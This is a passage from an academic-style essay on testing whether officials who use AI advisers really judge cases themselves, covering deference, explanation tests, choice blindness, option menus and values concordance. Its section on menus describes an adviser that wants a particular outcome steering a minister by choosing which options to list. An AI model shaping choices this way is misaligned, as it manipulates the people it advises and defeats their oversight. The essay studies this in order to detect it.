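Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the Dane County trial as a null result, and conclude from the wider research that judges do not seem to rely too much on such tools. The null reading is fair for accuracy, but the advice did affect the judge's decisions. They also report that judges followed the PSA 70 percent of the time when they had it. In the trial's own table that rate is 75.5 percent, and 70 percent is how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendations without the judge seeing them. Their conclusion about reliance is more convincing, since the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations. But the PSA is a simple score based on nine factors, and judges might defer much more to a system that read the whole file and argued for its recommendation.

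### Agreement, standby causes and unused control

The Dane County judge matched 70 percent of the recommendations without seeing them, so a judge who sees a recommendation and agrees with it would often have made the same decision anyway. Asking what someone would have decided without advice therefore can't show who made a particular decision. Hanna would have refused the warehouse worker's claim with or without an adviser, but that doesn't make her actual refusal a judgment. The archived-file test still works because it measures how she actually decides. She would have approved the same file if the adviser had recommended approval.

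Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes a more awkward case. Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if necessary, but would rather not interfere, so he waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he acted on his own and seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative.

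Critics such as David Widerker have asked how Black could know in advance what Jones was going to decide, unless something had already determined the decision. That matters for the debate about free will, but an agency's software wouldn't need to know in advance, because it could step in after the officer has clicked. Suppose a hidden setting changes any decision that goes against the adviser's recommendation to match it. Ines reads the warehouse worker's file and refuses the claim on her own assessment. The adviser also recommended refusal, so the setting does nothing. If a tester now gives her 40 reversed recommendations, the agency's records will match all 40, even if she rejected every one.

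Standby causes like this defeat any version of the test based only on final outcomes. A version based on the officer's own choice can still work, but the tester has to record what she clicked before anything can alter it. Recording the click isn't enough if the standby cause changes her mind before she clicks, for example if a manager phones every officer who is about to disagree with the adviser and persuades them to agree. The tester would then have to stop the calls during the test.

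In *Just Freedom* (2014), the philosopher Philip Pettit compares people who hold such unused power to a rider who gives a horse free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider is still in the saddle and can pull it back. Pettit's human example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she wants, but Pettit thinks she is not free, because she can do it only as long as he allows it.

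Hanna could argue that she is like the rider, because she lets the recommendations through but would step in if the adviser went wrong. If so, even complete agreement with the adviser would not prove that she had lost control. We can test her claim with the changed facts. An officer who responds to only 6 of 40 decisive facts can't correct the adviser, because she doesn't notice when it goes wrong. If she responded to 36, her control would be real. But she might still have checked the files only for obvious problems, in which case she would have controlled the outcomes without weighing most of the claims.

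Someone may also hold unused power over the officer. Suppose the agency's managers could dismiss anyone who disagreed with the adviser too often, but never have. Ines ignores the threat, judges each claim on the file, and passes the test. By Pettit's standard, she still decides only with her managers' permission. This doesn't conflict with Frankfurt's view of Jones, because a decision can be a person's own even if someone else had the power to prevent it. The test is still valid, but Pettit's point limits what a pass can prove. Ines judged these claims, but she might not be able to keep doing so if her decisions became inconvenient. To find that out, an assessor would have to read the agency's disciplinary rules and ask what happened to officers who disagreed.

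## Asking the principal to explain the reasons

Asking an officer why she refused the warehouse worker's claim takes ten minutes and concerns that specific claim, whereas testing her on archived files takes weeks and shows only how she usually decides. However, almost anyone can give some answer. Hanna never opened the file, yet she can say that the adviser recommended refusal and that it judges claims better than she does. That may be a good reason for her to refuse, but it doesn't explain why the man doesn't qualify.

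If the adviser is reliable and right about this claim, Hanna may even know that refusal is the correct decision. Philosophers call this testimonial knowledge, which means knowing something because a reliable source said so. Most of what people know about distant countries or the inside of the Earth is like this. But Hanna doesn't understand why refusal is correct.

### Knowing that and understanding why

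Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, breaks moral understanding down into six abilities, in an account she first published in 2009. Someone who understands why a moral claim is true can:

1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reasons;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reasons are slightly different;
5. supply the right reasons when she has only the conclusion;
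6. supply the right reasons for the conclusion in a similar case.

A new benefits officer can learn from a colleague that it is unfair to stop a man's benefit because he missed an appointment while he was in hospital, and she can repeat this accurately without understanding why. If she understands it, she will also see that it is unfair to punish a woman for missing an appointment when the agency forgot to update its records and sent the letter to her old address. She will also see that neither excuse covers someone who ignored the letter.

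Hills compares this understanding to know-how, such as the ability to swim, which people mostly acquire by practice. Such understanding helps a person judge new cases and lets her act for the right reasons, unlike a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to. In *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills later distinguished teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. An adviser that only names an option can give second-hand knowledge at best.

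Similar abilities matter in a disability claim, although it is not a purely moral question. Sullivan reports in *Understanding* that there is considerable agreement among epistemologists that understanding why something is so involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Sullivan denies that this makes understanding a kind of know-how, but an assessor can test for these abilities either way.

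*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing generally wrong with taking a moral belief on someone's word. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether they can fairly ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would gain if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Hills thinks people should use such advice to guide their own reflection, but Sliwa points out that further reflection could let self-interest bias the couple's answer. The friend may also be better at judging fairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. And testimony can include reasons. Someone who hears that a remark would be wrong because it is cruel learns both that it is wrong and why.

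Sliwa convincingly defends asking for advice, but her defence doesn't show that people who defer have decided for themselves. She is troubled by the case of Maria, who has lost all confidence and lets her husband settle every moral question. Sliwa thinks people who take testimony rely on others for a belief so that they can make their own decision, whereas Maria uses her husband to decide for her. This distinction is hard to make when the belief is "refusal is the correct decision", because an officer who accepts that has almost nothing left to decide. It is easier to make when the adviser passes on a reason. Tom learned from the adviser what the assessor saw, and he could still have found it unconvincing.

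### When trust is enough

Hanna could also appeal to a theory of when people should believe something on authority. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that doing so is reasonable if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. She should then let the authority's belief replace her other reasons instead of adding it to them. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority* that this holds whatever the belief is, so if the authority had believed the opposite, she would have had reason to believe the opposite.

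The argument for replacing one's own reasons is that people who sometimes override a better judge will be right less often overall. Arnon Keren objected that someone who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgment, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can recommend suspending judgment too. That reply doesn't work for an adviser that can only recommend approval or refusal, so an officer who doubts its recommendation may do better to order a second medical examination.

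Otherwise, Hanna seems to meet Zagzebski's condition. But Zagzebski's account of reasonable deference also exactly describes advice that replaces judgment, since the officer's own reasons play no part in her decision and she would have followed the opposite recommendation just as readily. Zagzebski accepts that moral understanding cannot come from an authority's testimony, although other people can help someone reach it. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) proposes a "Socratic" kind of authority that gives more of this help, by helping people see how much their own considerations count for and against a view.

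Hanna also needs reason to think the adviser is right about this claim, and its average record may be a poor guide if the claim is unusual. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, describe a way to test a single recommendation from a language model when nobody knows the right answer. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, then reword it without changing the decision, then add details, then move to broader or related situations. A recommendation gets a higher grade the more of these changes it survives.

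On 100 choices between two options, higher grades went with more agreement among independent human judges for all seven models, and the relationship was significant for six. That gives an officer better grounds for trust, but a stable judgment can still be wrong. A model consistently prejudiced against people with back pain could pass every stage, and Hanna would learn nothing about the warehouse worker's back even from a deserved high grade.

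Some decisions need little more than good reason to trust the adviser, such as a patient's decision to take the antibiotic her doctor prescribed. But an officer who owes it to a claimant to assess the claim herself must also understand how the medical findings lead to a refusal, because she has the authority to make that decision.

### What doctors ask their patients

Doctors face a similar problem when they ask for consent. A patient asked "Do you understand?" will often say yes to be polite. In the teach-back method, the doctor explains an operation and then asks the patient to describe in her own words what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. The doctor presents this as a check on the explanation, so that the patient doesn't feel tested. If she gets something wrong, the doctor explains it differently and asks again, until she can describe it correctly.

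Many doctors skip this. For a 2003 study, Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded American doctors' appointments with diabetes patients. The doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12 percent of the new concepts they introduced.

An agency could borrow from teach-back the idea that a wrong answer may be the explainer's fault. If several officers misdescribe the same kind of report, the adviser probably writes those reports badly. But teach-back mainly tests whether someone has taken in information. A patient can describe a hip replacement accurately and still agree to it only because the surgeon recommended it.

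### Four questions for the officer

To test whether an officer understands the rationale, an assessor has to make it progressively harder to pass without understanding. The assessor should pick a claim at random and question the officer within an hour of her decision, before she forgets the details, and in person, so that she can't consult a chatbot. The questions below concern the warehouse worker's claim.

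| Step | Example question | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Explain without the adviser's text | "Why doesn't he qualify?" | Reading the adviser's words aloud |
| Name the most important fact | "Which one fact counts most against him, and why does it outweigh the GP's letter?" | Reciting a list of considerations from memory |
| Predict the answer when that fact changes | "What if the assessor had seen him stop twice in pain while crossing the room?" | Memorising the main fact without seeing how it supports refusal |
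| Answer a new objection | "His GP has treated him for years and the assessor met him once. Why believe the assessor?" | Repeating the adviser's replies to objections it raised itself |

A principal with a good memory can pass the first step by paraphrasing the adviser. The question of which fact matters most is harder to prepare for, because the adviser's report may list five considerations without ranking them. If the report does name the decisive fact, this question adds little and the assessor has to rely on the later questions.

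An officer can also guess that the decision should change whenever the assessor changes a fact. The assessor should therefore include changes that make no difference, such as a brother who also receives the benefit. One yes-or-no question proves little, because a guesser gets it right half the time, but she would get five in a row right only about 3 percent of the time. This step only tests whether the officer can say how a changed fact should affect the decision. To test whether such changes actually affect her decisions, the assessor can change facts in archived files without telling her.

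The officer should be able to answer some objections and should concede others. Suppose the assessor examined the man a week before his second fall. If the refusal depends on that examination, the officer should admit that the refusal may be wrong. An officer who defends it against every objection may be good at arguing, but she hasn't shown that she understands the claim.

Tom would do well on the first three steps. He can explain that the assessor saw the man cross a room without apparent pain, and he would approve the claim if the assessor had seen the man struggle. If he were told about the date, he might sensibly ask for a new examination. But he would be hearing the date for the first time, from the person testing him. The person testing an officer should therefore record separately how well the officer answers an objection and whether she already knew the facts behind it.

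### Sincere reasons that made no difference

Even a good explanation may have nothing to do with how the person decided. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had any effect, nearly everyone said no.

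In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

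A third experiment suggests where such reasons come from. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect. Both groups may have been describing what they thought would move a reader. An officer's reasons may likewise be the ones any colleague would suggest after reading the same file.

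Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They don't conclude that people can never report their reasons accurately. Still, if people can be this wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings seconds earlier, an assessor shouldn't treat an officer's explanation as a record of how she decided.

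Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13 percent) straight away, and at most 26 percent including those they reported only afterwards.

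Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, like a person who had chosen a blonde woman but praised the other woman's dark hair. But others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so explanations given afterwards aren't always inventions. Hall et al. got similar results with jam and tea (*Magic at the Marketplace*, 2010). Participants detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

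Choosing a face or a jam takes a moment and requires no reasons, so an officer who has weighed a medical file would probably notice a switch more often. The agency could test this by taking a clear claim she decided the day before, reversing the decision on a test copy, and asking her to explain it. If she fluently defends a refusal she never made, her explanations are weak evidence of how she decides.

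People also overestimate how much they can explain. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues found something similar in 2021 when they showed people without technical training explanations of an AI system's predictions. These people thought they understood the system less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

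These results support asking the four questions, because trying to explain something exposes the illusion. They also show why an agency learns little from having officers tick a box to confirm that they have understood the adviser's reasons.

The reasons an AI adviser gives may not have produced its recommendation either. Vardi and Sedoc cite research showing this for language models. If the reasons are sound, Tom can still base his own refusal on them, but he shouldn't treat them as evidence that the adviser weighed the claim properly.

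### Good judges who cannot explain

Some people with good judgment are bad at explaining their reasons. In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection, sometimes before laboratory tests showed it. The nurses often attributed this to intuition. When the researchers interviewed them in detail about particular babies, the nurses described the signs they had noticed, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

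Sliwa's comparison with reading X-rays fits such cases. Her later *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. By Sliwa's definition, an officer who reliably recognises an unfair refusal could understand why it is unfair without being able to say much about it.

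An assessor can allow for this by asking for decisions instead of explanations. The officer could approve or refuse ten versions of a claim, each differing in one or two facts, with no recommendation on the screen. If she gets nearly all of them right, she responds to the reasons even if she can't name them. Questions about particular cases may also help, as they did with the nurses, because "What would have made you approve this one?" is easier to answer than "What is your reasoning?"

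The agency should be more sceptical of intuition than a hospital would be. Nurses usually find out within days whether a baby was ill. A benefits officer may learn that she wrongly refused a claim only if the claimant appeals, and she may never hear about a wrong approval. She has therefore had far less chance to learn which of her hunches to trust. A claimant also needs to know the reasons for a refusal to challenge it, so giving them is part of the officer's job, and one she hasn't done if she can't explain her decision, though she may have judged well.

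### What a pass and a fail show

An officer who gives good answers to all four questions understands why the claim fails. But she may have worked it out only after signing the refusal, or during the interview, so passing doesn't prove that this understanding produced her decision. Failing is often more informative, because she can't have refused the claim for reasons she doesn't understand.

Suppose an agency interviews officers about 200 refusals. In half of these cases the officer judged the claim herself, and in the other half she deferred. Officers who judged the claim pass 90 percent of the time. Those who deferred still pass 40 percent of the time, because many are experienced enough to construct a good explanation on the spot. The officer therefore judged the claim in 90 of the 130 interviews that end in a pass, and in 10 of the 70 that end in a fail. So a pass raises the chance that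 she judged the claim from 50 to 69 percent, while a fail lowers it to 14 percent. These figures are invented, and a pass would be stronger evidence if fewer people could improvise.

The step at which an officer fails also suggests why she failed. If she forgets details in the first step but predicts every changed case correctly, she probably has a poor memory or trouble putting things into words. If she explains the refusal fluently but can't say what would follow from a different fact, she has probably learned the adviser's wording. If she can't answer an objection because she has never heard of the fact behind it, she may understand the argument but not know the file.

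## Checking whether rejected options were considered

An officer can explain why refusing the warehouse worker's claim is better than approving it and still have missed a better option. If the assessor examined the worker before his second fall, the sensible decision may be to order a new examination. But the agency's adviser recommends only approval or refusal, and an officer who compares those two may never think of a third option. Asking her to explain her choice tests how well she understands it but doesn't show which alternatives she considered.

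### How a menu can settle a choice

An adviser that controls the list of options can steer a decision without recommending any of them. Suppose a minister could clear a backlog of claims in five ways. If she knew about all five, she would rank them in this order: hire staff, simplify the form, extend existing awards, pay overtime, hire a contractor. An adviser that wants her to extend awards can list only the last three. She will weigh them freely and choose to extend awards.

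If the adviser knows her ranking, it can get her to choose any option by putting it on a shortlist with only options she ranks lower. A shortlist of *k* options needs *k* − 1 lower-ranked ones. With five options, the adviser can therefore get her to choose any of her top three using a shortlist of three, or any but her last using a shortlist of two. She could still explain her decision well, and she would change it if extending awards turned out to be illegal.

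AI systems already write lists of options. In a US military experiment called DASH 3, they drafted courses of action for battle managers. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of those that people drew up in about 19 minutes. Commanders therefore have good reason to use the system's list, but the 97 percent figure measures only whether the listed plans were viable. The list can still leave out the plan a commander would have preferred.

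Short lists of options also save effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a shopping assistant built only to help its user. The assistant adds options until the chance of including something better no longer justifies the extra time she would spend comparing them. Saving her time is a fair reason to narrow the choice, and a more open one than withholding information for her own good, provided she can ask for the rest.

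Including the best option isn't always enough, though. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes another model, in which an assistant shortlists two products, including the one the buyer would value most. Comparing the two can still lead her to buy the worse one.

### A procedure for finding the missing options

An assessor can compare the adviser's menu with the principal's own.

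1. Before the advice appears, the principal lists every option she would take seriously, including waiting or looking for more evidence. The software saves the list so that she can't change it later.
2. After the decision, the assessor compares this list with the options that she discussed once she had seen the advice.
3. The assessor asks for the best case for the runner-up, in terms that someone who favours it would accept.
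4. The assessor asks what finding would have reversed the choice.

Suppose Officer A lists approval, refusal and a new examination before reading the advice, but her notes afterwards mention only approval and refusal. She may have had a good reason to drop the examination, such as the man having had one last week. If she can't give a reason, the advice probably removed the option without her noticing. Advice can also widen her judgment, for example by suggesting a time-limited award that she hadn't thought of and then considers seriously.

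A good answer to the last question names something that could plausibly turn up, such as a scan that shows nerve damage. "Nothing" is a bad answer, and so is "proof that the assessor invented the whole report". Officers who get stuck could borrow the premortem, which *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recommends for project teams. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. An officer could imagine that a tribunal has just overturned her refusal and write down the reasons.

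### When "I don't know" disappears

The option to put off a decision is easy to overlook when an adviser always answers and so never suggests waiting. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI assistant about buying something. The assistant offered options, places to buy or conditional preferences in 52 of them, and it never advised the person to drop or postpone the purchase. The sample is too small to show that such advice is rare, and some of those people may have had no reason to wait.

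Experiments provide better evidence that advice can make people less willing to suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly.

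In the first experiment, some people could ask the model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used wrong answers the researchers had saved in advance. In the last three experiments, some people also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table shows how often people declined without AI and with it.

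| Experiment | People | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers on request | 314 | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| Saved AI answers on request | 310 | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| The same, plus a question about confidence | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| Saved answers on request, with reminders of the payments | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| Saved answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

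When no money was at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions that they didn't know. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without payments, and from 38 to 74 with payments.

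Payments helped a little. People asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of the payments on declining, but found no sign that it did.

The payments also explain why people with AI rarely declined to answer. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only if a person is more than 50 percent sure. With the AI's advice, people were 74 percent confident on average, so declining, though still possible, seemed unnecessary. But they got only 17 percent right and declined 2 percent, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

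Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong. This doesn't seem to follow, because nobody had told those people that the tool was wrong. Someone who expects an AI system to know about films has some reason to accept its answer, just as Officer B has some reason to follow an adviser that is usually right.

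The design also can't show what happens when advice is mostly accurate. People who get the right answer from a reliable source should stop saying "I don't know", so a similar fall in that response might then be an improvement. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of these questions correctly, though all three that the researchers checked missed the hardest one. The experiments used only one kind of question and small payments, and the researchers didn't record whether people looked anything up elsewhere.

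An agency can check this by counting how often officers order further evidence with and without the adviser. If the share falls from 12 percent of claims to 2 percent, senior officers should review a sample of the claims that were decided at once, because the adviser may have resolved real doubts or only hidden them. The adviser could also decline to advise on some claims. But Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with financial advice in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* and found that it led people who considered themselves experts to accept more of the advice they did get, while others tended to accept less.

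### Can the adviser widen the choice?

When an adviser shows too few options, one obvious remedy is to have it show more. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* with 228 American critical care doctors, who chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors saw a single recommended treatment, and others saw two or three options to consider.

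Doctors who saw several options chose the best treatment 47.9 percent of the time, about the same as doctors without AI (47.1 percent). Doctors who saw one recommendation did so 56.3 percent of the time, though the difference between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance. Doctors who saw several options chose a listed plan in 38.5 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent without AI, and the list influenced them about as much when its options were poor. Doctors who saw a single weak recommendation more often changed it into a similar but better plan. Adding options to the adviser's list is therefore no substitute for asking the principal to write down her own options first.

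Another approach is to explain why the recommended option is better than the one the person had in mind. Suppose a doctor is considering medication B and the AI recommends medication A. In a contrastive explanation, the AI would say that B works faster but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs, whereas an ordinary explanation would list only A's merits.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI's explanation was that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. A separate model, trained on other people's choices, predicted which exercise people were likely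 to choose. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone.

On the final five, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47 percent right, compared with 39 percent for ordinary explanations and 32 percent for no AI. While the AI was helping, the two explanation groups had been about equally accurate. So the contrastive explanations seem to have taught people something about choosing exercises, at least for the length of one session.

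They were no better at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI recommended a poor exercise, the alternative it discussed was even worse. This is another case of the menu problem, because people carefully compared two wrong answers while the right one was further down the list.

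Choosing first didn't help either, although it had reduced reliance on bad advice in earlier research. In one group, people made their own choice before the AI explained why its recommendation was better, and they followed wrong advice 59 percent of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. An assessor should ask the principal herself to make the case for the runner-up, because an adviser's comparison mainly explains why the runner-up was rejected.

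Several AI advisers might supply the missing side of the argument. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in Japan predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Alone, people were right about 64 percent of the time, and each AI adviser was right 70 percent of the time. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on income and dating, but not on reoffending. With five advisers, they did not do significantly better than with one on any task.

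People were much more likely to switch to the majority's answer when the advisers all agreed. On the income task with three advisers, people who disagreed with the majority switched 84 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44 percent if it was split. When they were right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 21 percent of the time against a unanimous panel and 60 percent against a split one. Some of this switching was sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often, but some people also described feeling pressure to go along.

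In panels of five, a single dissenter made people switch their answers less often on the reoffending and dating tasks. A three-to-two split left people less confident and no more accurate than before the advice. An agency that uses a panel should therefore keep it small and show officers the minority's reasons. It should also check that the advisers are really different, since five copies of one system can easily produce a majority. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people only two possible answers per question, so they couldn't test whether a panel would raise options that a single adviser misses.

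### Good judges who consider one option

The procedure assumes that good judgment involves comparing options, and many experts don't compare them. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders about 156 decisions in difficult fires. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average. Fewer than 12 percent of the decisions showed evidence that the commander had compared two or more options. In over 80 percent, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response.

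The commanders were describing past fires from memory, and people can be wrong about how they decided. But the interviewers asked first about deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when they found no comparison, so their method probably exaggerated how often commanders compared options.

A commander like this would struggle to list options or argue for a runner-up, yet he plainly makes his own decisions. Kahneman and Klein explain that commanders test the first plan that comes to mind by imagining carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan, and if they can't fix it, they move on to the next one. Such a commander should be able to answer the question about what would have reversed his choice, for example by describing the sign of a weakening floor that would have made him pull his crew out.

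The commander's first option also comes from his own experience. If an AI system shows him a plan before he has sized up the fire, he may still test it well, but he didn't think of it himself. The defence of considering a single option therefore doesn't apply to an officer who considers only the one her adviser supplied.

Kahneman, who studied the errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied its successes, agree that intuition deserves trust only when the work contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A person's confidence is not a good sign that either condition is met. Firefighting mostly meets both, while long-term political forecasting doesn't. Even a good fire commander may lack the right experience for an unusual fire in a skyscraper, so an assessor should judge intuition task by task.

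An assessor can therefore skip the list and the runner-up when the principal has this kind of tested skill and thought of the option herself. The list and the runner-up also make little sense when the principal has only seconds to act, or when a rule allows only one lawful decision, as with the certificate of terminal illness. Benefits officers rarely learn whether their decisions on doubtful claims were right, so they should take the full test on those claims.

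### Going through the motions

Officers who know the procedure can fake it. They can pad the list with options nobody would choose, or get a chatbot to write the case for the runner-up. If the same two sentences in favour of approval appear in forty refusals, the officer is probably pasting them in.

A blind reading can expose subtler pretence. The agency picks claims that senior officers consider close calls and gives a colleague the deciding officer's case for each option, without her decision. If the colleague can nearly always tell which option was rejected because the case for it is so weak, the officer isn't trying to make a good case for it.

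An officer could also make an excellent case for approval and still follow the recommendation to refuse. The test on archived claims can detect this if it changes the finding that she said would have reversed her decision.

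## Checking the choice against the principal's own values

A benefits officer owes each claimant an assessment, so the four tests check whether she made one. Her own values should rarely matter outside close cases like the one Ines refused. People who ask for advice about their own lives don't owe anyone a reasoned decision, but they have to live with the result. If the warehouse worker has to choose between an operation on his back and a year of physiotherapy, a persuasive adviser could leave him with a treatment that doesn't fit what he cares about. Medical researchers call this fit "values concordance" and have tried to measure it since the 1990s.

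### Knowledge, attitude and action

In 2001, the psychologists Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie published the multidimensional measure of informed choice, developed for prenatal screening. They defined an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, agrees with the person's values and leads to action. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Eight multiple-choice questions test knowledge, and more than four correct answers count as good knowledge. Four questions on seven-point scales measure the person's attitude to the screening test, and a total above 22 out of 28 counts as positive. Researchers also record whether the person took the screening test.

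Four invented women show the possible results.

| | Knowledge (out of 8) | Attitude (out of 28) | Took the test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 7 | 26 | Yes | Informed choice to accept |
| Beth | 7 | 9 | No | Informed choice to decline |
| Carla | 3 | 26 | Yes | Uninformed, because she knows too little |
| Dina | 7 | 9 | Yes | Uninformed, because she acted against her attitude |

Dina's result is the most useful warning. Perhaps her midwife booked the test as a matter of routine and Dina went along with it.

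Sprosen and colleagues report that the cut-offs cause problems because researchers set them differently. The figures of 4 and 22 are medians. If a research team uses its own group's median for knowledge, at least half the group will fail however much they know. A woman who scores 20 for attitude counts as negative, even though her score is well above the neutral 16, so if she takes the test, she is classified the same way as Dina.

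The measure also leaves out deliberation. Amal could have read the leaflet, passed the quiz and then taken the test only because her midwife told her to. *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test* added a question about deliberation. Among the pregnant women in that study, 99.2 percent made a choice in line with their attitude, but only 75.3 percent also knew enough and had deliberated. Without the requirement to deliberate, about 85 percent of the choices would have counted as informed. Most of the difference comes from 48 women who understood the test, favoured it and took it without thinking the decision through.

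### Predicting a choice from stated values

Researchers can fairly easily compare a person's attitude to a single test with whether he takes it. When a patient chooses between treatments, they first have to work out which treatment his values favour, and they do this in several ways.

Suppose the warehouse worker rates the importance of his goals from 0 to 10, giving 10 to relieving pain and 8 to avoiding surgery. When asked directly which treatment he prefers, he says he isn't sure. He then has the operation.

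The simplest method is to compare the patient's stated preference with the treatment. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial with hip and knee arthritis patients, used this method and counted patients who were unsure of their preference as mismatched. By that rule, the operation doesn't match his values.

Another method is to check the choice against only the person's most important consideration. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 people with a history of cancer to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. In two of the three groups, they predicted each person's choice from the consideration that person ranked first, or second if survival came first. The warehouse worker puts pain relief first, so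 the operation matches the worker's values if it relieves pain better.

A third method uses statistics. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, had patients rate seven goals and fitted a model that predicted from their answers whether they had had surgery. With invented weights and only two goals, such a model might look like this:

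probability of surgery = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = −1 + 0.4 × (relieving pain) − 0.5 × (avoiding surgery)

For the warehouse worker, *z* is −1 + 4 − 4 = −1, which gives a probability of 27 percent. Sepucha and colleagues counted surgery as a match only if the probability was above 50 percent, so his operation is a mismatch. If he had rated avoiding surgery at 3, the probability would have been 82 percent and the same operation would have matched.

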